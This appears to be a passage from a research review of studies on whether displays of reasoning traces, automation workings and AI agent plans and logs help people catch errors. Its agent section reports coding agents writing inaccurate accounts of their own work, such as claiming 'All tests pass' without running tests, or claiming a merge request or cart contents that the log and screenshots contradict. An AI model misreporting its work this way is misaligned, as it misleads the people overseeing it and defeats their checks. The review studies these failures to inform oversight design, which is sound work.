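There is better evidence that the plan made errors harder to locate. Of the people who pointed to a step in a flawed example, 21 of 22 picked the right one with the plain steps, compared with 12 of 21 with the plan. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in 250 tries, although the study made many comparisons. The examples may also have been odd. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step with the plan could say what kind of error it was, while 10 of the 21 who found it with the plain steps could.

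Students noticed more than 90% of the planted errors in every format, even when the model had been asked only for a direct answer. The study's design made errors easier to notice than they would be in ordinary use, because each student saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could compare a flawed version with a correct one.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, avoided this by giving each of 125 people only one format. The problems were again school arithmetic with planted errors, but every format contained the same reasoning. People found 73.5% of the errors in plain text, 80.6% when they could move through colour-coded steps one at a time, 82.5% when the steps looked like lines of code, and 85.6% when a diagram joined each value to the values it came from.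 People with the diagram were also the fastest, at 58 seconds a question compared with 65 for plain text, and participants liked the diagram best.

This is the clearest case of a better display helping people check the same steps. The main reason for caution is that only 50 of the 500 explanations in the researchers' collection had no errors, although people also had to say which step was wrong.

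### What readers fail to miss

Readers can check only what a trace includes. Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) tested how much harder it is to notice that something is missing. They showed each of 800 people one picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in the rest the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

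| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Sensitivity (d′) | Agreement with the verdict, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | | 4.21 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 |

People were about twice as sensitive to a contradiction as to a missing step, with each flaw compared against sound reasoning. A missing step hardly changed how much they agreed with the verdict. This is worrying because missing steps were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models. A hint that a model uses but never mentions is also an omission, and usually a harder one to notice, because the surrounding text may be coherent.

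The participants knew to look for errors, since the first question asked whether the reasoning contained one. People reading a trace for their own purposes may look less carefully. But moral judgements are hard to check, and people might notice a gap more easily in a proof or a calculation.

### Sounding certain

A trace can also influence people through its tone. Park and colleagues reworded the same reasoning with phrases such as "without doubt" or "perhaps". Confident wording lowered the odds of a person reporting an error by roughly 40% compared with neutral wording. That estimate combines sound and flawed reasoning, so people may have become less willing to report any error, real or not, without becoming worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

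Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check simple factual claims with a language model's help. Some of the model's reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt, regardless of whether the reasoning was sound. People accepted 96% of the answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 84% when it expressed doubt, and 91% when there was no such sentence.

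People paid some attention to the content of the reasoning, accepting 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. But flawed reasoning can come with a right answer. In one example, the model correctly answered that Miami is not on the West Coast, though its reasoning placed the city in California before concluding that it was on the Atlantic. Rejecting the answer because of that error would have been a mistake. The study therefore shows that bad reasoning makes people warier, but not that reading the reasoning helps them catch wrong answers.

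It also varied when the reasoning appeared. One group saw it immediately, another after a short delay, and a third only if they pressed a button. The timing made no significant difference to how many answers people accepted or how much they trusted the model. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

### Easier to read

Raw traces are hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, rated reasoning about events that overlapped in time. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, they gave R1's raw traces 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.28 for explanations written after the answer, 4.54 for summaries of the traces, and 4.84 for traces that a program had built from the relevant facts. The raw traces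 were also by far the most mentally demanding.

People also rated the summaries as having fewer gaps than the full traces (4.54 versus 3.33). A summary of under 100 words almost has to leave out more than the trace it shortens, so these ratings can't be a good measure of completeness. A smooth text probably feels more complete than a long one full of second thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues didn't test whether any of the texts helped people judge answers.

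*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a program meant to make R1's traces easier to read without discarding anything. Another language model divides each trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the result, and writes a short summary of each. Readers can open a phase to see the original text, and can view the phases either as blocks that fill the screen or as a timeline.

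Eighteen people used a block view, a timeline view and plain text, each with a different problem. They described the model's strategy better with the views (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with plain text (1). They could say how much of the trace was checking to within 0.3 percentage points with the block view, compared with 14.6 with plain text, but this was hardly a test because the program displayed the figure. With the block view, 13 people found the point where the model became confident, compared with 11 with plain text and 8 with the timeline.

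One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters", and all but one preferred the views. But the views made no difference to how well people judged the answers, because nearly everyone was right with every format. One of the three problems asks how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which most people can work out faster than they can read a trace about it.

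Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a test that was more likely to show a difference. Eighty participants checked four answers to school arithmetic problems, two of which were wrong. Some saw an ordinary trace, and the others saw one that gave each step's goal and assumptions and linked it to the earlier steps it used. In both groups, people who spotted a mistake could describe it and have the model try again.

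People rated the rewritten trace as easier to use (6.09 versus 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 versus 5.43), but they judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary trace. Only 13 of the 37 people with the rewritten trace recognised either of the wrong answers as wrong, compared with 24 of the 43 with the ordinary trace. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 15. Among those who recognised one, the model's next attempt was right 36% of the time with the rewritten trace and 60% with the ordinary one. These results give no sign that the rewriting helped people catch errors, though they don't show that it did harm.

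| Study | Format people favoured | Result with that format | Result with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer, most often called helpful | 58.3% of answers judged correctly | Trace: 60.4% |
| Lim and colleagues | Plan first, by two votes | 12 of 21 located the faulty step | Plain steps: 21 of 22 |
| Felder and colleagues | Interactive views | 17 of 18 and 16 of 18 judged the answer correctly | Plain text: 17 of 18 |
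| Schröppel | Rewritten trace | 62% of answers judged correctly | Ordinary trace: 68% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Diagram | 85.6% of errors found | Plain text: 73.5% |

The format people favoured helped them judge better in only one of these five studies, the one with the diagram. One possible reason is that the diagram added almost nothing to read, whereas the rewritten trace was about three times as long as the ordinary one because each step had to repeat its context. Another is that a diagram of a calculation shows where each number came from, which people need to know to check the calculation.

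### Difficulty, and what the reader already knows

The difficulty of the problems explains some of the disagreement. People can judge answers to problems as easy as the one about Natalia's clips correctly without using the display, so no format can do much better than another. On problems as hard as those in the engineering exam, they may see every step and still be unable to tell whether it is valid.

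But difficulty can't explain why people did so much worse with Schröppel's school arithmetic than with the planted errors that Lim and colleagues used. The source of the errors may matter more. The model in Schröppel's experiment gets about 95% of such problems right, and the few it gets wrong may have confusing wording that could also mislead a person. A researcher who plants an error, by contrast, usually puts it in one step, where a careful reader can find it. Experiments with planted errors may therefore make traces look more useful than they are.

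The reader's knowledge also seems to matter. Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they could solve it. The table gives the share of answers that people then judged correctly.

| Could you solve this problem? | Answer alone | Trace | Summary | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I know the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| I might, given time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
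| No | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

The trace appears to have helped people who couldn't solve the problem straight away, who did no better than guessing without it. Those who said they knew the answer did worse with the trace. They had already written down their own answer and could have compared it with R1's, so reading a long trace may have led some of them to abandon a correct answer. The summary didn't make this group do worse, but it helped less than the trace did among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time.

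These groups are probably small, especially the first, because the researchers deliberately looked for people who couldn't solve such problems. People also sorted themselves by saying whether they knew an answer, and some who said they did were presumably wrong. A better test would recruit both people who can reliably solve the problems and people who can't, then randomly assign people in each group to see the trace or the answer alone.

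## Whether operators supervise automation better when they can see its workings

An operator supervising a machine often can't take their time the way someone checking a finished answer usually can, because the machine keeps working while they read and they may have other things to watch. Reading a display of the machine's workings takes attention, so the display helps only if what operators learn from it matters more than what they miss.

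Researchers call an operator's grasp of a changing situation *situation awareness*. In a 1995 theory, Endsley divided it into noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

### A vehicle that plans its own route

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned those three parts into a model of what a machine should show its operator. Level 1 is the machine's current actions and goals. Level 2 is the reasoning behind them, including the constraints considered. Level 3 is the predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction is.

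An unmanned vehicle can illustrate all three. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes a route planner that divides the map into three-metre squares and gives each a cost. A clear square has a cost of 1, an obstacle has an infinite cost, and threats such as suspected bombs raise the cost of the squares around them. The planner picks the route with the lowest total. Suppose the direct route crosses 200 squares but passes a suspected bomb that adds 150, for a total of 350. A detour across 280 clear squares has a total of 280, so the vehicle takes it.

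| Level | What the screen might show | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The detour on the map, with the vehicle's position and destination | Predict where the vehicle will go next |
| 2 | The suspected bomb, marked as the reason for the detour | Overrule the vehicle if someone has already cleared the bomb |
| 3 | Arrival in 14 to 20 minutes, with a wide range because the state of the road is uncertain | Decide whether that is soon enough |

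Operators don't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that one in a hurry might manage with just the proposed action and its likely result. They also recommend considering ranges instead of exact probabilities, because people tend to misread exact ones. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%.

Perelman and colleagues tested their displays on ten laboratory employees. Participants first drew the route they thought the vehicle would take. The area between the drawn and actual routes averaged 6,866 squares with the old display, which only joined the start to the destination, and 1,195 with the new one. But the new display showed the exact route, so participants only had to copy it.

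In a harder test, the ten participants had to work out whether the planner had been avoiding bombs, signal jammers, both or neither. Nine did better with a display that scored the route on each criterion, and the average improvement was about 16%. But all ten had already answered the same 44 questions without that display, so practice could explain some of the gain.

Chen and colleagues' more demanding standard is that operators should accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They think a good display should reduce operators' trust if it reveals that the machine is unreliable.

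### Plans for defending a base

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, applied this standard to a simulated military base. College students directed unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. A program suggested which vehicles to send and by what routes, and the students chose among its plans. They saw the basic plans alone, with the program's reasons, or with its reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

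Students accepted more of the correct recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones when they had more information. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army laboratory's work, the fullest display produced the best performance without slowing decisions or raising students' reported workload.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different layout and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. The fullest display again produced the best decisions, and reported workload again did not rise, but this time students took longer to decide. Better decisions are worth the delay when an operator has a minute to spare, but may not be when the operator has only ten seconds.

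Both experiments compared fuller displays with simpler ones, so neither shows what the simplest display contributed. Each fuller display also included everything in the simpler ones, so no group saw the predictions without the reasons. The predictions might have helped just as much that way.

### "Dense fog ahead"

Operators can also stop checking a system that is usually right. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) examined how the amount of information a system gives affects this complacency. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reason and how old the information was, such as one hour.

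In the first experiment, participants had information about the original route but not the alternative. Those who saw the reason for the recommendation were less complacent and chose routes better than those who saw only the recommendation, without reporting more workload. The benefit disappeared when participants also saw how old the information was. The researchers suggest that people found the age ambiguous, which is plausible, since fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened.

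The two groups that did worse also reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that did best, so choosing displays by how much operators trusted RoboLeader would have favored the wrong ones.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and reasons no longer gave a clear benefit. They seemed to harm the performance of people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. Reasons are apparently most useful when they add information that operators can't already see.

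### Watching a robot squad member

The Army laboratory also tested understanding directly. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues had 45 students monitor a simulated robot travelling with soldiers. One group saw icons for the robot's current condition, such as its battery. A second group also saw zones that would help or hinder the robot, and a third saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty. The simulation paused so the students could answer questions, such as which resource had most recently been reduced.

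| | Condition only | Condition and zones | Condition, zones and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on four questions that every group could answer | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Named the current-condition icons as useful | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Named the zones as useful | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Named the predicted-condition icons as useful | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

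Workload did not differ reliably between groups, and no two groups differed reliably on any of the four questions. Participants did not need the zones or predictions to answer those questions, so the results could show only whether the extra information interfered. On questions about the zones, the two groups that saw them did about equally well.

When asked what was useful, most people with the fullest display said they relied on the basic icons, and nobody mentioned the predictions. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the extra information couldn't have helped participants who didn't use it.

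A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues found some benefit. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display while watching for threats. According to the 2018 review, participants answered more questions correctly about the robot's reasoning and its future when the display showed predictions as well as reasons. Also showing uncertainty didn't help further, and workload stayed the same. The gains were small, and participants could presumably answer some questions about the future by reading the predictions on the screen.

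### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Students are a poor substitute for working operators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) instead reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The table combines that paper's account with details from a review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022).

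| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation did | Ran individual components, such as controllers and protective systems | Carried out procedures across the plant, such as a cold start-up |
| How crews could see its activity | Beside each component, on separate detailed displays and through spoken messages | On separate displays of its past, current and coming actions |
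| Performance | Faster responses to faults, more deviations detected, more goals achieved | No gain in goals achieved, fewer deviations detected, fewer checks made |
| Reported workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Higher in experiment 2 only | No difference |

The displays helped crews supervise small automatic devices but not a program that had taken over whole procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume the benefit extends to such programs.

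The placement of the information, as well as the kind of automation, may explain the difference in results. In the first two experiments, much of the information appeared beside equipment that the crews were already watching. In the third, crews had to look at separate displays, which could explain why they noticed fewer problems in the plant. To test this, researchers would need to show the procedure program's activity on the main displays and compare the two layouts.

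The evidence for improved situation awareness is also weaker than the evidence for improved performance. Crews rated their own awareness higher when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed, but van de Merwe and colleagues point out that these ratings may measure confidence more than awareness. The third experiment used a different measure and found no improvement.

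### Automation that pilots didn't know about

Hiding automation from operators also has risks. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing left the software out of the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In two fatal crashes, faulty sensors activated the software, and the pilots had to fight a system they could not see or understand.

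Skraaning and colleagues argue that a display of the software's activity could have helped the pilots greatly. A simple notice that the software was active might have provided much of that help, so the crashes are better evidence for showing what automation is doing than for showing its reasoning. Skraaning and colleagues don't think every system needs even a notice. A car's stability control corrects skids silently, and they see little reason to explain it to a driver during a skid.

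### How often the displays help

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 papers, just over half of them about military tasks.

At least six papers reported that operators worked faster or more accurately when they had more information. Like the count of animation experiments, this count doesn't account for the size of the gains, and some papers found a gain on one measure and a loss on another.

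Of the nine papers that measured situation awareness, two found an overall improvement, three found an improvement only on some measures or in some conditions, and four found none. Better performance therefore doesn't always come with better measured awareness, perhaps because operators can get the right choice from a display without learning much about the machine.

Workload rose in two papers. In one, people looked at the display for longer, which may only mean they were using it. In the other, they rated the task as more physically demanding, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Workload stayed the same or fell in the other papers that reported it. Chen and colleagues had expected more information to mean more work, but a display can also save operators the effort of working out what a machine is doing.

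Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, however, combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that showing automation's workings improves performance on average. The displays may still have an effect. The systems differ greatly, and Skraaning and colleagues note that designers have disagreed about which information belongs to which of the three levels.

Newer experiments look more favorable to displays, partly because they use similar tasks. In several of them, people choose the best unmanned vehicle for a mission with the help of automated advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that fuller information made people better at judging whether the advice was right, sped up their correct decisions and reduced their workload. Telling them how confident the automation was did not make them more accurate. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) also found higher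 accuracy, faster decisions and lower workload. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports that accuracy rose by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, in earlier experiments by the same University of Western Australia team.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. They had expected it to help most without one. A recommendation may give people something specific to check, much as a prediction did for students watching algorithm animations.

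Evidence on whether better awareness improves performance is mostly indirect. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between the two. Skill could produce both, so the correlation doesn't show how much performance would improve if a display raised awareness.

### Too little time to read

A display that helps operators may not make up for a lack of time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which vehicle to use. Fuller information made them more accurate, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

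Designers can use visual cues to reduce how much operators have to read. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed map on which a vehicle's icon is larger if the vehicle can arrive sooner and more solid if its equipment suits the task, so an operator can see why the planner passed over the closest vehicle. They also describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each piece of information was. When the work was demanding, accuracy fell less among people who saw the colours than among those who didn't.

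A display can also work without showing everything. In an air traffic study by Bass and colleagues, showing uncertainty graphically helped, but adding the aircraft's projected paths did not significantly improve accuracy.

### What an operator brings to the display

Operators usually look at a display to make a decision, such as whether to accept a route. Visitors watching the R5 robot had nothing to decide, so they had less reason to focus on any particular detail.

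Operators may also have information that the machine lacks. The 2018 review gives the example of a program that bases its plan on three constraints, when the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant. If the program shows its reasons, the operator can tell it to ignore that constraint. A casual observer reading the same reasons might not know enough to question them.

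Experience also makes a display quicker to read. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people interpreted symbols much more efficiently if they were used to doing so. A nuclear operator who already knows what a valve does only has to learn what the automation is doing to it.

The evidence that a defined task helps is better than the evidence that training helps, because most participants were not professionals. Of the 17 papers that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used people without expertise in the job. Only four used people with expertise, and two of those four papers counted ordinary drivers as experts. The students who monitored the squad robot had about 45 minutes of training.

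Later studies have included more professionals. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on automated collision avoidance, reports that transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload. Still, the highly trained nuclear crews gained nothing measurable from the displays in their third experiment. A direct test would compare how much professionals and beginners improve when given the same display and the same task.

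## Whether people catch an AI agent's mistakes by following its plan and actions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Unlike the automation in a power station, whose actions engineers decide in advance, an agent works out its steps as it goes and may take a different route each time. Its user can't learn the correct procedure beforehand and watch for departures from it, so they have to judge from the display whether each run went well.

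### What the user sees

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program in which an agent operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year.

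The program first shows a plan, which the user can edit. Then it lists the agent's actions one by one, with a summary of each group, next to a live view of the browser. It also keeps screenshots. When the agent finishes, it gives an answer and a short explanation of how it got there.

These displays look alike on the screen but come from different places.

| What the user sees | Where it comes from | What it can miss or get wrong |
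|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent writes it before starting | Steps that the agent later drops or adds |
| Log of actions | The software that runs the agent records each use of a tool | The reasons for an action, and anything the agent didn't try |
| Descriptions and summaries | The agent writes them as it works | Differences between the description and the action |
| Screenshots | The browser | Anything off the screen or between two pictures |
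| Final report | The agent writes it at the end | Most of what happened |

An agent's log and screenshots come directly from its run, as the R5 robot's display did, but the agent writes its own descriptions. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and what the screenshot showed. One Magentic-UI user ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the agent's written statement that three items were in the cart, but the cart held only two.

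### Reports that agents write about their own work

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and final reports from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. On average, the report mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so a low figure was inevitable. The researchers also counted only the last message of each session as the report. If a developer made several requests, that message may have covered only the last one, which would make the reports look less complete than they were.

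Some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching test files without running any tests. Another said it had created a request to merge its code, but the log showed only that it had looked at existing files and results. Nobody knows how common such claims are. The researchers had a language model check them, but a person who reviewed 99 of its verdicts agreed with only 56%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the rest.

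Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. An agent that learns something from a file often should change its plan, so an abandoned step is not necessarily a mistake. Developers were no more likely to correct the code later when the agent had departed further from its plan. But a user who has approved a plan can't assume that the agent followed it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this pattern is built into their measure, which reduces the plan, log and report to sequences of six kinds of action, such as reading and writing. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the report can't be closer to the plan. Still, in the sessions with the largest departures, the typical report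 was closer to the plan than to the log. The log is therefore a better guide than the report to whether the agent kept to its plan.

### Approving a plan

Many agents ask the user to approve a plan before they start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can judge such plans. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm and booking a flight. Three of the plans were perfect and three were flawed. Some people could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

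Judging from the published figures, people who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the perfect and the flawed ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Letting people edit the plans did not help. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time.

But even people who judge a plan correctly can't reliably predict the result from it. A flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still led to the right outcome 78% of the time when the agent carried it out without help. A perfect plan for a trip to Japan did so only 6% of the time, because the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

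People sometimes fixed a flawed plan by editing it. The plan for buying euros and selling dollars put both transactions in one step, although the agent could take only one action per step. The agent never completed this task when nobody could edit the plan, but succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when people could. Editing also made the perfect plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

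Following the actions helped more on the trip to Japan. People who could check and correct each action got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for people who couldn't. More than three-quarters of the people who could correct actions still ended up with the wrong trip, even though they could check the itinerary on the screen.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its particular mistakes are weak evidence of how today's agents fail. The finding that people couldn't tell good plans from bad ones is more likely to still hold, because newer models also write plans that sound sensible.

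A plan may be more useful when people have to question it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without adding to people's mental load. But people thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful.

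### Setting out to watch, then drifting away

Once the agent starts, the user has to decide whether to watch it. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched to catch errors or wrong assumptions. This sometimes worked, as when one of them stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder.

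But most of them found the running text hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. They couldn't predict whether a task would take seconds or much longer. Eleven said they switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. One person who kept watching still regularly missed when the agent finished. Another, who said "I basically trust it," had no technical background and couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all.

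Pu and colleagues then observed 16 people as they used agents to make short videos or simple web applications. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute. With the ordinary display, people spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs. They switched away much more while making videos than while making applications. The screen showed little more than a spinner during video tasks, but text and code kept appearing during application tasks. A display that keeps updating may therefore help hold people's attention, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

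The researchers also tested Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's display that points out decisions the agent made without being asked and suggests ideas to explore. With Sidecar, people spent only 13% of their waiting time in other tabs, and six noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. But they rated the mental demand at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 2.5 without it, and many paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code. The study didn't count the errors people caught, so it can't show whether those who stayed in the agent's tab supervised it better.

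People may also stop paying attention while still at the screen. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) reports that software engineers were most engaged during planning and became less engaged as the agent worked. They favoured the easiest checks that the task was complete, and looked more closely only when those failed. In interviews with 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a common shortcut was treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A false "All tests pass" would especially harm someone who relies on that shortcut.

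Paying less attention can be sensible when a mistake would matter less than the time needed to find it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners monitor agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task seems, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are. But people may also stop checking because an agent has done well so far. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent's work at first, then became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. As agents become more reliable, their remaining mistakes could therefore become harder to catch.

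### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time in Magentic-UI. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve to compare prices at an aquarium.

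In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. These were therefore joint failures of the person and the agent.

The second study tested three shorter displays. People looked at a finished task and decided whether the answer was correct. They could still open the full trace.

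| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order, as a diagram | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short account of the answer, linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

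People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which focuses most on the agent's process. Half of the participants said at least once that they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

Asking "Would I have done the same thing?" is a weak test because it checks the agent's choice of steps but not how well it carried them out. In the aquarium task, a sensible person would also open the website, look up the prices, multiply them by four and compare the total with the cost of the passes. The agent can take all of those steps and still guess that the five-year-old's ticket costs $20 when it costs $30. The total for four visits would then be $40 too low, but the sequence of steps would look right.

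Asking that question can still help people notice a missing step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent, which had to find reviews written by parents, never checked whether a reviewer had a child.

The difference between the flowchart and the specification is less certain than the percentages suggest. Each display came with its own tasks, and those for the flowchart may have been harder. Even if the tasks were equally hard and every judgement were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. People with the specification also spent longer on it and went back to the full trace more often, so they may have caught more errors because they read more.

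### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant text and screenshots, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages and averages.

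| | Standard trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors faster with the new design (Hedges' g = −0.65, an effect size corrected for small samples), but their overall accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). They caught the same number of errors with both displays, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting two more right answers.

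When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new design than with the standard trace (g = 0.85). With the standard trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubt was a useful sign of an error. With the new design, it no longer was. The green tick beside each requirement may be partly responsible, because it appeared whenever the agent wrote that it had met the requirement, even if it hadn't.

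All of these estimates are very uncertain because the samples were so small. The 95% range for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new design could have made people considerably worse or much better. The range for speed (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so people may not have become any faster. The range for confidence (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero, and it is based on 11 missed errors with each display. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the displays.

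These studies are too small to establish which display is best, but they can reveal how people go wrong. Several participants, for example, independently gave the same bad reason for accepting an answer. None of the three studies included people who saw only the agent's answer, so they can't show whether following its actions helps at all.

### Why a coding display did better

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with VibeTrace, a display for coding agents that draws a run as a branching diagram, with an icon for each action and failed actions marked in red. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, five with VibeTrace and five with the plain text log from a terminal. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it.

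People answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They were also faster with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds a question compared with 100 with the log.

Differences between the tests are a more likely reason why these results are so unlike Magentic-UI's than differences between the users, since both groups had experience with agents. People who are asked what caused an error know that there is one, whereas Magentic-UI's users had to decide whether anything was wrong. VibeTrace was also compared with a plain log, which is a weaker baseline than the trace with summaries and screenshots used to test the new Magentic-UI design. And because VibeTrace's developers wrote the questions, they may have asked about things that it shows well.

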